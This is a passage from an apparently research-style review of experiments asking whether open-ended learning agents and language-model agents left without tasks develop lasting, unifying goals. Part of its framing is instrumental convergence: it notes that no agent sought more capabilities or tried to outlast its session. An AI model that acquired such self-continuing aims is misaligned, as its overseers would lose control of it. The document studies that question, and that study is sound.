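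The test also could not detect an aim that the agent has under every goal, because that aim would be present before and after the change, and in the agent with the wiped memory.

### AdA and SIMA 2

XLand's agent mostly applied skills it already had. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also from DeepMind, describes a successor, AdA, that has to discover how each new world works. Tasks in XLand 2.0 have extra rules, some of which may be hidden from the agent. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube are close together, both vanish and a purple cube appears. During training, the agent gets up to six trials per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the end of the episode.

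Repeated trials give the agent a reason to explore. Suppose it knows a method that earns 0.3 per trial, but could spend one trial earning nothing to find a method that earns 0.8. With one trial left, experimenting only loses the 0.3. With two left, experimenting earns 0.8 in total instead of 0.6, and with six left it earns 4.0 instead of 1.8. AdA would be a good subject for a test of means-end dependence because its inputs include information about the current trial and the time. If it explores for the sake of the goal, it should explore less when those inputs show that the current trial is the last.

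AdA's curriculum resembles the earlier ones. One version compares the agent with a player that does nothing. Another keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret and replaces the lowest whenever it finds a task with a higher estimate. After training, AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did, without changing its weights. It typically uncovered the hidden rules in its first trials and refined its solution in later ones. But the goal is still an input, and the memory is wiped before the next episode, so AdA can't carry what it works out about one task into the next.

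*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, replaces XLand's formal goals with ordinary language. The agent is a version of the Gemini language model trained further on recordings of people playing commercial video games, mixed with some of the kind of data used to train Gemini originally. It takes the screen image and an instruction as input and produces keyboard and mouse actions. It can break a general request into steps and discuss its plan with the user. It can also act in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that turns a text description or an image into a 3D scene the agent can move around in.

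SIMA 2 can improve without human players. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. SIMA 2 has learned new skills this way in games it hadn't trained on and in worlds from Genie 3. As with OMNI, a lasting interest in certain kinds of task could come from the model that proposes the tasks.

XLand's agents started with random weights, so any goals they developed came from their training there. SIMA 2 started from Gemini, which had already learned from human writing, so if SIMA 2 turned out to have a lasting aim, it would be difficult to know whether open-ended training had produced it.

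### Training for any goal

XLand, AdA and SIMA 2 all reward an agent for pursuing whatever goal it has been given. For XLand and AdA, the quantity that training raises is roughly

J = average over goals g of (the return when the agent is given g)

Suppose an agent also liked stacking cubes and spent a tenth of every episode on it. Under most goals it would lose up to a tenth of its reward, so training would gradually weaken the habit. XLand's filters would help weaken it, since they select tasks on which the agent isn't yet doing well. This training favours readiness to take up any goal and drop it when the episode ends.

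The training also gives the agent little reason to plan for the long term. With XLand's discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than a minute away count for almost nothing, and rewards in the next episode don't count at all.

None of this rules out a lasting aim, because an agent could pursue one without doing worse at its given goal whenever that goal leaves time to spare. For example, two cubes placed next to each other tend to stay there, so the agent could spend the rest of the episode on something else. The agents in the recorded episodes didn't, which is modest evidence that they had no such aim. But they may have learned to keep still because moving around risks knocking the cubes apart.

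### Whether shared skills could become aims

The main counterargument is that some skills help with almost every goal. An agent in XLand nearly always benefits from exploring, getting hold of objects and knowing where the other players are. Training might turn these skills into goals of the agent's own, just as CoinRun's agent came to head for the end of the level.

XLand's agents have tendencies that hold across many goals. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent seeks out other players to see what they are doing, whatever its own goal is. It also tags a player holding an object it needs, whatever that player intends. When it can't find a way to its goal, it throws objects around.

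It also learned to avoid conflict. In one game, the agent could earn its reward by putting either of two equally distant spheres on an orange floor, while the other player wanted the yellow one on a grey floor. Stooke and colleagues played 13 versions of the agent, saved at different points in its training, against one another. The more training a version had, the more often it took the sphere the other player didn't want, even though this did not necessarily raise its average score in that game. The agent seems to have a standing preference for avoiding conflict, but this could still have been useful in the many competitive games it trained on, since early versions that did not avoid conflict scored less and less as their opponents improved.

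A tendency can appear under every goal and still serve whichever goal the agent has. It would be an aim in its own right if the agent acted on it even when doing so reduced its reward. Some of XLand's goals are negated, which makes such cases possible. For example, an agent that held objects for the sake of holding them would do badly when its goal was not to hold them. The task with the rolling sphere is a small example of a tendency that reduced reward. The best fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, and earned reward only while the sphere was falling. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and blocked it. If the earlier agent was too inclined to pick things up, further training seems to have reduced that inclination, though the earlier agent may just have been less skilled.

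The evidence is clearer that a generally useful subgoal doesn't emerge by itself. Staying free to move helps with nearly any goal, so under the instrumental convergence hypothesis we would expect agents to value it. In some test tasks, the agent was supposed to build a ramp across an inescapable chasm to reach an object on the far side, but it fell in and stayed stuck. The training worlds had no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to assume they can't get trapped. The agents had learned the subgoals that their training tasks rewarded. The agents that survived in Atari games without a score had learned to avoid death in much the same way, from games in which dying left them worse off.

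One can look for an aim that an agent has under every goal by giving it a goal for which all policies are equally good. Such goals are easy to write in XLand's goal language. Stooke and colleagues point out that a goal has this property if it is always met, such as "hold the purple sphere or don't hold it", or if it can never be met, such as "hold the purple sphere and don't hold it". They removed goals like these from their evaluation tasks because an agent's score on them doesn't depend on its skill. For the same reason, the agent's behavior under these goals would be useful evidence of its preferences.

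If the given goal is all that drives the agent, it should mostly stand still under the first goal, as it did once the sphere was trapped. Under the second, it should keep rearranging objects, as it did with the cubes, because it would still be looking for a solution, though this might look like curiosity. Both goals would be unfamiliar, so some of its behaviour might be arbitrary. If the agent gathered objects under both goals, in one world after another, that would be much better evidence that controlling objects had become an aim.

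## Experiments with agents that choose their own goals

XLand's agents did not choose their goals, so they had few chances to show a preference among them. An autotelic agent, which generates its own goals, can show one in every episode.

### The autotelic loop

An autotelic agent repeatedly generates possible goals, selects one, attempts it, judges whether it succeeded, and learns from the attempt. For example, an autotelic mouse might list "pull the lever", "reach the water bowl" and "carry the cheese to the nest". It might select the lever because it has recently been getting better at pulling it. It would then try for 50 steps, check whether the lever is down, adjust its policy, and return to its list.

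A lasting aim would most likely show in the first two steps. A mouse that cared about its nest would keep proposing goals about the nest and pass over most others. Goals tend to be interchangeable in the learning step. In a common technique called hindsight learning, a mouse that heads for the lever but ends up at the water bowl also learns from the attempt as if it had been heading for the bowl.

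Researchers in this field mostly measure how many goals an agent can master. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) focuses on problems in which an agent can keep learning skills and an observer would keep finding some of them new. An agent could meet that definition even if none of its skills served any of the others.

### Learning progress in CURIOUS

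Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used learning progress to select goals. Their agent was a simulated robot arm facing two cubes on a table. It had four types of goal: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, picking up a cube and placing it somewhere, and stacking one cube on the other. In about a tenth of its episodes, the robot tested itself on a random goal. It compared its recent success rate on each type with its earlier one and called the difference LP. It then selected type i with probability

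p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

where N is the number of types and ε is the share of selections made at random. Suppose ε is 0.4. The robot's success rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 for pushing and from 0.1 to 0.15 for placing, and has not changed for reaching or stacking. It will push 58% of the time, place 22% of the time, and reach and stack 10% of the time each.

The vertical bars mean that a loss of skill counts as much as a gain. If the robot's success at reaching then fell from 0.98 to 0.73, reaching would rise from 10% to 40% of its practice. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that models of curiosity in neuroscience need the same feature.

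In the run that Colas and colleagues plotted, the robot learned to reach, then push, then place, then stack. It had mastered reaching after about 10,000 episodes, and made little progress on placing or stacking before about 35,000. Around episode 80,000 it began to forget how to place a cube, and the formula led it to practise placing again. To test this response, the experimenters shifted the robot's perception of one cube partway through training. Robots that selected goals by learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while robots that selected at random took 78,000. Their advantage also grew as the experimenters added impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach.

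The robot returns to a fading skill because the formula responds to change, not to the skill's value. The return therefore need not be a sign of an organising drive, even if it looks like an effort to preserve what the robot has learned. If the robot's success at placing fell to 0.1 and stayed there, LP would return to zero, and the robot would practise placing no more than any other goal where its success rate was steady.

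In CURIOUS, the robot learned to reach before it learned to push, and reaching probably helped it learn to push, since one network controlled both. But it didn't practise reaching in order to push, because the learning progress for each goal type depends only on the robot's record with that type. If the experimenters had removed the second cube, the robot would have had just as much reason to practise reaching. Colas and colleagues also defined the four goal types by hand. They left a hierarchy to future work, suggesting that a second CURIOUS agent with higher-level goals could choose goals for the first.

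### Predicting progress on 25,000 goals

CURIOUS could keep a separate record for each type of goal because it had at most 11 of them. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to select among 25,000 goals, most of which it would rarely or never try. Their agent was a small language model that acted in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text. Each goal paired an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of objects. Growing a lion takes plants, and growing plants takes water, so the goal is impossible if the set has no water.

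| Type of goal | Share of the 25,000 goals |
|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% |
| Grasp an object | 16% |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% |

MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at a given goal. It also keeps older versions of this predictor and estimates learning progress as the difference between the old and new predictions. Because the predictor gives similar answers for similar goals, one success at growing a lion raises the estimates for growing other carnivores.

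After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN's agent succeeded at least 90% of the time on every type of achievable goal. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the goals involving carnivores. Another agent learned faster than MAGELLAN's, but only because the experimenters had sorted the goals into types for it and grouped all the impossible ones together.

In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced every goal with one the agent had never seen. When they did this while the agent was making rapid progress on carnivores, it continued with the new carnivore goals. Its preference for carnivore goals therefore outlasted the particular goals it had practiced, which is a modest form of persistence. When they made the switch while the agent was making no progress on anything, the agent with the experimenters' groups found learnable goals sooner than MAGELLAN did.

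Little-Zoo's goals depend on one another more than those in CURIOUS. An agent has to obtain plants in order to grow a lion, so within that episode the plants are a means. But when the agent selected "grow a plant" as its goal, it did so based on its estimated progress on that goal. The selection rule doesn't account for what plants make possible later. Gaven and colleagues also built the sequence from plants to carnivores into the world, so the agent didn't create it.

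### Whether people choose by learning progress

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people choose activities in a similar way. In the experiment, 382 people guessed which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked. The monsters came from four families. Three families' preferences followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth's were random. After 15 practice trials with each family, people played 250 more trials with whichever families they chose. The experimenters told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the other 186 no aim.

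People without an aim spent 33% of their trials on the easiest family and between 21% and 23% on each of the others. People preparing for the test spent 37% of theirs on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. Having an overall aim made people more willing to attempt hard tasks, but it also led some of them to waste effort on one that was impossible to learn.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each person's choices:

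U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

Here U is the attraction of a family, PC is the share of correct guesses in the person's last 15 trials with it, and LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later of those trials. The weights w differ from person to person. The formula with both terms fitted best for more than 70% of people in each group. Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families they were getting wrong.

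This is good evidence that people notice their own progress and use it, but weaker evidence that they seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 in the group without an aim and 0.06 in the other, and individual weights varied so much that many people must have preferred families where they were not improving.

In a second experiment, reported in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it, and that both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. But *The Curious U* points out that the learning-progress theory doesn't specify how the brain would compute progress, and that several quite different mechanisms would fit.

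Learning about one monster family did not help people with another, so Ten and colleagues could not have observed anyone doing a dull task for the sake of a later one. The experiment also lasted no more than about an hour. The researchers leave the growth of momentary curiosity into a lasting interest for future research.

### LMA3 and goals written by a language model

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMA3, an agent that, unlike CURIOUS and MAGELLAN, has no list of goals supplied by its designers. It acts in a text-based kitchen with a few ingredients, tools and pieces of furniture, and the kitchen resets after every 25 steps. ChatGPT describes what the agent achieved in each episode, which gives the agent goals to repeat. It also proposes new goals and judges success, with an error rate of about 9% in those judgments.

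For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picked at random from goals it had already achieved. After that, ChatGPT read a record of the last episode and up to 60 mastered goals, then proposed a larger goal made up of two to four of them. For example, it combined frying a yellow potato, roasting a red apple and putting both on a dining chair into one goal. The agent could later use a goal like this as part of a still larger one.

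LMA3 discovered about 9,000 goals in 10,000 episodes, though some differ only in wording. The goals ranged from "slice a yellow potato" to "waste food". But the larger goals that ChatGPT proposed were nearly all recipes, which Colas and colleagues attributed to the narrowness of the kitchen. Adding these larger goals only slightly increased the variety of what the agent achieved. Eleven more imaginative examples in the prompt for describing episodes had a bigger and more lasting effect.

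The run of recipes probably arose because ChatGPT, like most people, associates kitchens with cooking, not because the agent had a settled interest in it. The agent did not continue any project from one episode to the next, and the food it prepared disappeared at each reset.

Later goals do build on earlier ones here, but the prompt required this. ChatGPT had to find instructions that would help achieve a new goal and leave out any that did not. The part of the system that acts did not represent the connection between goals. It stored the shortest sequence of actions it had found for each goal and replayed those sequences one after another, so it could not drop a step that had become pointless.

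### Voyager in Minecraft

Minecraft players explore a vast landscape, gather materials and make tools, and the game sets no final objective. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected GPT-4 to the game through code. GPT-4 is prompted first to propose a task, then to write a program that carries it out. A third prompt has it check whether the task is done. GPT-4 gets up to four attempts at each task, and revises the program between attempts using the result of that check and any error messages. Programs that work go into a skill library, where later programs can reuse them.

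Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. The table shows the number of rounds it took to make the first tool of each material, averaged over three runs. AutoGPT is a program that breaks a large goal into smaller ones.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
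| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

Two simpler agents with the same broad instruction to explore never made even a wooden tool, so an overall goal in the prompt wasn't enough to organise an agent's activities. Replacing the proposed tasks with tasks in random order cut the number of items by 93%.

Voyager's progress from wood to diamond looks like the pursuit of a long-term goal. Much of it came from the instructions for proposing tasks, which contain something close to each of the three marks of a unifying goal:

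- The prompt states an "ultimate goal" every time, which is to discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible and become the world's best Minecraft player.
- It allows Voyager to repeat a task only when it needs more resources for a harder one, which is a rule about means and ends.
- It forbids some activities outright. Voyager must not build a shelter, even at night, because it should keep exploring.

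Voyager's prompt also includes instructions to look for rare resources and make tools from better materials. The order in which it makes them comes from the game, whose recipes require players to work through simpler tools before they can make diamond ones. GPT-4 had already learned a good deal about Minecraft in training, but it sometimes proposed making items that do not exist in the game, such as a copper sword.

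The skill library is better evidence of something Voyager built for itself. Without it, the agent's progress tended to level off, so earlier programs did help with later tasks. But the library stores abilities rather than goals. When Wang and colleagues gave it to AutoGPT in a new world, AutoGPT completed three kinds of task at least once that it had never managed before. An experimenter could test whether Voyager gathers wood to make later tools by giving it a full set of diamond tools and seeing what it still gathers. It would be more revealing to delete the rules about upgrading and repetition and see whether Voyager still progresses from wood to diamond.

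### The proposal to give robots a purpose

Some roboticists think agents that choose their own goals need an aim from outside. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) complain in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* that such robots "get hooked on any possible experience deemed interesting" and so learn shallow skills that nobody needs. They propose giving the robot a purpose, meaning whatever its designers or users want from it.

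Suppose a user wants a robot to sort fruit into containers. The robot forms an internal version of this purpose that doesn't depend on any particular place, which Baldassarre and colleagues call a desire. In one kitchen, the desire leads to the goal of putting bananas in a basket, and in another, the goal of putting apples in a pot. The robot learns some desires from its users, and designers build in others, such as keeping the battery charged. A robot that worked this way would have a unifying goal by design, because the desire would persist from kitchen to kitchen and determine which skills were worth learning.

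Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a simple version with a simulated robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user told the robot, for example, to learn to manipulate blue objects, and a language model identified the matching cube. The robot then started each attempt near that cube and earned rewards for novelty, for staying close to the cube and for lifting it. It learned to put the cube in a box, which two systems without a purpose had not begun to learn. However, it lost some skill with the other cubes.

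This experiment shows that a purpose can focus a robot's learning, but it provides little evidence about what happens without one. The other two systems had no reason to prefer blue cubes to green ones, so their failure to specialise in blue doesn't mean their behaviour lacked direction. The robot with a purpose also had a head start at every attempt and extra rewards for lifting. Cartoni and colleagues trained it only three times for each purpose.

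The complaint that led to the proposal is more informative. It comes from people who build these robots, and it fits the reward formulas, which imply that an agent rewarded for learning will move from one thing to the next. However, the builders care about whether the robot is useful, not whether its goals are unified. Baldassarre and colleagues also worry that a robot might explore only a small part of its surroundings. A robot that explored only one drawer would be as useless to its owner as one that tried everything, but its goals might be much more unified.

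Giving a robot purposes does not guarantee that its goals will be unified, either. A robot with desires to sort fruit, charge its battery and collect pictures of fruit has to decide which to pursue first. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the arbitration of desires and list it as an unsolved problem.

### Where the hierarchies came from

In all four systems, the agent learned skills that made other skills easier, but no agent learned from its own experience that one goal was worth pursuing for the sake of another. The selection rules in CURIOUS and MAGELLAN cannot represent that relation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 can, but their weights stayed fixed during the experiments. Their information about means and ends came from their earlier training and their instructions, and experience could change their proposals only through the records in the prompt.

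van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe this limit in their scale of robot autonomy. Some robots only work out how to do an assigned task, while others also choose their own subgoals. Robots capable of open-ended learning go further, but even they have a "meta-task", which is to learn as much as possible. Van Lier and colleagues reserve the setting of final goals for full autonomy, and leave that outside their discussion. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) likewise observes that in autotelic systems a signal or generator built by engineers still defines what counts as progress.

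An experiment can't show whether agents develop unifying goals if its designers wrote the goal into the prompt. Voyager's instructions could still supply a real unifying goal for the system as a whole, just as a woman whose parents raised her to run the family bakery may organise her whole life around it.

A better test would use an agent that can revise how it chooses its goals. *Hyperagents* (2026) is a step in this direction, since it concerns systems that improve their own mechanisms for producing novelty and progress. If such a system started with a plain rule for seeking novelty and repeatedly rewrote it to favour one kind of project, that would be much stronger evidence of unification than anything in Voyager. Designers may hesitate to give agents this freedom. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) says current language-model agents still work from externally defined objectives,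 and warns that an agent able to set its own goals and develop its own reward functions may diverge too far to remain a useful creative tool.

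## Language-model agents left without a task

Voyager's prompt included an ultimate goal. Researchers can study what a language-model agent aims for without one by giving it somewhere to act, somewhere to keep notes and no task. Any aims that appear must then come from the model, its surroundings or the program that keeps it running. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried this or something close to it. They are also the closest researchers have come so far to testing whether agents unify their goals by reflecting on them, because the agents could write down a conclusion about their aims and reread it later.

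### An island with nothing to win

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the longest of these experiments, reported in *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026). They connected Claude Code, a programming assistant running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island has eleven flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent reads a list of where everything is, and it can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, which the team left the agents to discover.

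Every hour, a program restores the island to its starting state and clears the agent's conversation. Only the agent's own files remain: a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it has written. Thirteen agents, all named Eko, started from the same state and each ran alone for 30 hours without a score. Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) quotes Nathan Cloos, who led the project, as saying that the team wanted as few constraints as possible.

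Two features of the set-up still pushed the agents to do something. Each agent read in a persona file that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

### What the thirteen agents did

The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes, drew pictures on the ground with them, invented sports and sometimes rested. They also ran experiments. Agent 1 threw a cube straight up during a jump, expecting it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32. The agent suggested that the cube had picked up some of the agent's upward speed, and predicted that a throw made while falling would go lower than one made from a standstill. The throw made while falling reached about 16, compared with about 20 from a standstill. Six agents discovered this effect, which the designers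 hadn't known their simulator allowed.

The agents had identical starts but went on to do very different things. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 9 spent most of hour 4 spelling its name in cubes, played basketball in hour 10 with the ring as a hoop, and went bowling with the rock in hour 11. From hour 15 to the end, it laid a different pattern on the ground every hour.

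Agent 9 did many activities at first and fewer later, as unification predicts. But a novelty seeker might have done the same. The island never changed, so by hour 15 the agent had probably tried most of what its few objects could do, while it could still arrange twelve cubes in practically endless ways. Patterns may have been the only source of novelty left, like the unopened red boxes in Schmidhuber's example.

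### Goals the agents dropped

The paper describes the agents as holding their goals lightly, and there are many examples. Infobae reports that when its tower collapsed, agent 3 arranged three of the fallen cubes into a piece it called "Hubris" instead of rebuilding. Agent 11 planned a four-armed compass of 22 objects, settled for one arm, and walked ceremonially along it. Agent 13 made sixteen new cubes for a five-level tower on top of the rock, couldn't get past the second level, and left to do something else. A catalogue of play in 23 runs, some with other models, lists 682 episodes, and 520 of them fall within a single hour.

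However, agents often dropped these goals after repeated failures, which is different from losing interest in them. The instructions for compiling the catalogue don't distinguish between the two. They count any episode in which an agent alters, abandons, suspends or reinterprets its own goal as evidence that the goal was secondary to the activity. Agents could also persist with difficult goals. Agent 1 tried to climb the Spire in its first hour, fell short, and kept returning with new methods until it succeeded in hour 5.

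Agent 10's juggling is a more telling case. It recorded 50 successful cycles with two cubes, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to go up and come down. It had been grabbing the cubes back just after letting go. It cancelled the record, corrected its notes and did ten real cycles in 31 seconds. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent was juggling for its own sake. If so, the juggling didn't serve a larger aim that organised the rest of the run.

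### Themes that outlasted the resets

Agent 12 looks like the opposite case. In its first hour it tried to plant the ring on the Spire as a flag, and over the next few hours it threw cubes onto hilltops and laid out a compass and a clock face. From hour 5 on, it drew a new figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, by the paper's count. The figures included a letter E, a comet, a heart, a Christmas tree and a sailboat. The catalogue also lists 25 figures but has none for hour 18. The paper elsewhere reports a figure for every hour from 2 to 30, so one is probably missing from the catalogue.

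At the start of a session, agent 12 would review the shapes it had made and choose one it hadn't made yet. In hour 5 it found a program it had written for building clock faces and chose not to use it, so as to make something new. In hour 22, after getting stuck among its cubes again, it threw all twelve out of the way before building, and it routinely did this from then on. It called its last figure, a fish, the third piece in a nautical set with the anchor and the sailboat.

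Agent 13's theme was putting a "trophy" on each of the eleven hills. It set out to do this in hour 3 and again in about a dozen later sessions, under the name "Grand Slam". In hour 23 every hill had a trophy by a rough count, but one was bare by a stricter count, so the agent made a long trip to fetch a cube for it. When it needed more cubes in hour 25, it made new ones with the rock rather than take five from the trophy on the Spire. Agent 11 returned in several sessions to building what it called Trinities, each made of the rock, the ring and a cube on a hilltop, until all but one hill had one.

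These themes make the figure of 520 single-hour episodes partly misleading. The catalogue lists each of agent 12's drawings as a separate episode, so the count doesn't reflect the continuity between them.

### What the notes carried forward

After the 30 hours, the team gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each in a fresh copy of the island, and compared these agents with 13 others whose notes were empty.

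| Task | After 30 hours on the island | With empty notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two managed only four cubes | About the same |

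The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. The team checked this by deleting one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and running the edited and unedited versions five times on each task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of one to land a cube on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Agent 7 built taller towers after the team deleted its false belief that it should throw cubes onto a tower rather than place them.

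These tests concern skills, and the team did not delete agent 12's list of drawings or agent 13's record of Grand Slams to see whether the agent's theme would disappear with it. It probably would, because the other agents had the same weights and also started with empty notes, yet took up different themes. If the agents have lasting aims, those aims are in the agent running with memory, not in the policy.

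One transcript from the tower task shows how an agent can use a new discovery for a goal it already has. An agent with empty notes built two towers and declared that twelve cubes allowed no more. It then explored a little and noticed an extra cube near the rock. It threw the rock to see whether more cubes would appear, kept throwing until it had enough, and raised its total to five towers. Agent 13 did something similar with a goal it had chosen itself. Soon after discovering mid-jump throws in hour 5, it used one to put a trophy on the Spire from flat ground.

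### Without the persona, and with other models

The persona file is an obvious possible cause, since a model told that it loves exploring may explore for that reason. To test this, the team ran five more Opus agents without the file and with a minimal prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the persona wasn't essential, although these agents still had the same inviting island, note templates and messages telling them to continue.

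Changing the model made more difference. The team ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the persona file. Both groups did a much narrower range of things than the Opus agents. The catalogue lists an average of 38 episodes of play per run for Opus, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time tidying files or resting.

Some of these agents seem to have been looking for a hidden task. One GPT-5.5 agent typed "Begin", the message that had opened its session, into the island's chat to see whether it did anything. Later it went from landmark to landmark, climbing several, to say the word there. It also raised the number of cubes above 50 in three sessions, apparently in case the total triggered something, and was working towards 50 again when its run ended. A Kimi agent noticed that there were twelve cubes and twelve landforms and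 guessed that each cube belonged on one of the landforms. It kept returning to this idea between hours 3 and 12, although nothing happened.

An agent like this may have a lasting aim of finding out what its designers want from it. That aim would explain why it tries some things and ignores others, and it persists through the resets. But we would expect this aim in a model trained on tasks that other people set, so it isn't evidence that exploration leads to unified goals.

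### Ten cycles of writing

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents had no environment to act in, but they could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a reflection and a plan, which it received at the start of the next. Szeider told the agents in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but also that they were designed for "continuous exploration".

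Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups by the agent's behaviour. In seven runs the agent built projects over many cycles, in four it experimented on its own behaviour, and in seven it turned to philosophy, mostly about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
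| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Szeider suggests that the GPT-5 and o3 runs reflect a strong bias from training towards completing tasks. Runs may also have been similar because he set most of the models to choose their words with very little randomness. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 had one of the lowest randomness settings and its three runs all differed.

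Within a run, each activity could build closely on the one before. One o3 agent decided to build a knowledge base and began reading about ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It then thought of a negative scent that would mark bad routes. Over the remaining cycles it turned the idea into an algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code, which it couldn't run. But ten cycles leave time for only about one project, and since every cycle opened with the plan from the last, continuing was the easiest thing to do. The study doesn't show whether the agent would have moved on to a related project or a completely different one.

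One of the Gemini runs comes closest to unification by reflection. The agent asked the operator what its function was, and the operator replied that it was to explore without guidance. The agent combined this answer with its own definitions of curiosity and emergence in a written statement of its identity. It then predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading the statement instead. The agent had recorded a purpose for its later self and consulted it before acting, which is roughly what proponents of unification by reflection expect. However, the purpose came from the operator and was too broad to rule out any activity.

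The operator influenced other runs too. A Claude Opus 4.1 agent started with the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, then moved on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness. It turned to scientific theories after the operator questioned its use of Gödel, and ended by reflecting on finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal.

No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. Under the instrumental convergence hypothesis, an agent with a strong long-term aim would have reason to do both. The absence of these behaviors is only modest evidence against such aims, because the runs were short and the agents had few means of acting on them.

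### A small model and its programming exercises

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The agent could read, write and list files on a computer. It was prompted to be curious, and a built-in step required it to propose a task whenever the user hadn't given it one. This makes the study a weaker test of what an agent does unprompted.

Left to itself, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that check for perfect and square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute them to the model's training data. The agent solved the tasks well but did not build on earlier ones.

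The agent also sometimes repeated a task from one run to the next simply because it had forgotten to record doing it, or had written down the result without the task. When prompted to record the task, the action and the outcome together, it proposed more varied tasks. If a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run but soon lost the request because it hadn't stored it.

An observer who saw only the list of tasks might have mistaken this forgetfulness for a lasting interest in square numbers. Agent 12's notes on the island, by contrast, helped it avoid repeating figures because they listed the ones it had finished. The way an agent keeps records can therefore make its behavior more repetitive or more varied without any change in its goals.

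Longer runs exist, but they give agents something to aim for. According to *Emergence World*, by the blogger aigovernancelead, the company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds for 15 days each in May 2026, with ten agents per world. The agents had professions and needed a currency to survive. Fortune (2026) reports that the world run on Grok ended in extinction within four days, after 183 crimes. These worlds may show how groups of agents behave under pressure, but an agent that has to earn currency to survive has a reason to behave steadily whether or not it has developed any aims of its own.

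### Where the aims may have come from

The MIT team introduced hourly resets because, without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. So an agent left to run for a long time may simply stop, rather than settle on a unifying goal or keep searching for novelty. Even with the resets, agents sometimes answered message after message with a single full stop. The instruction to continue also seems to have prompted new goals. In hour 16, agent 13 had finished its Grand Slam and written its closing notes when the program sent the instruction to continue. The agent then decided to put a cube on top of the rock it had just landed on a hill. Some of what looks like an agent's drive to find the next activity therefore comes from the program that prompts it.

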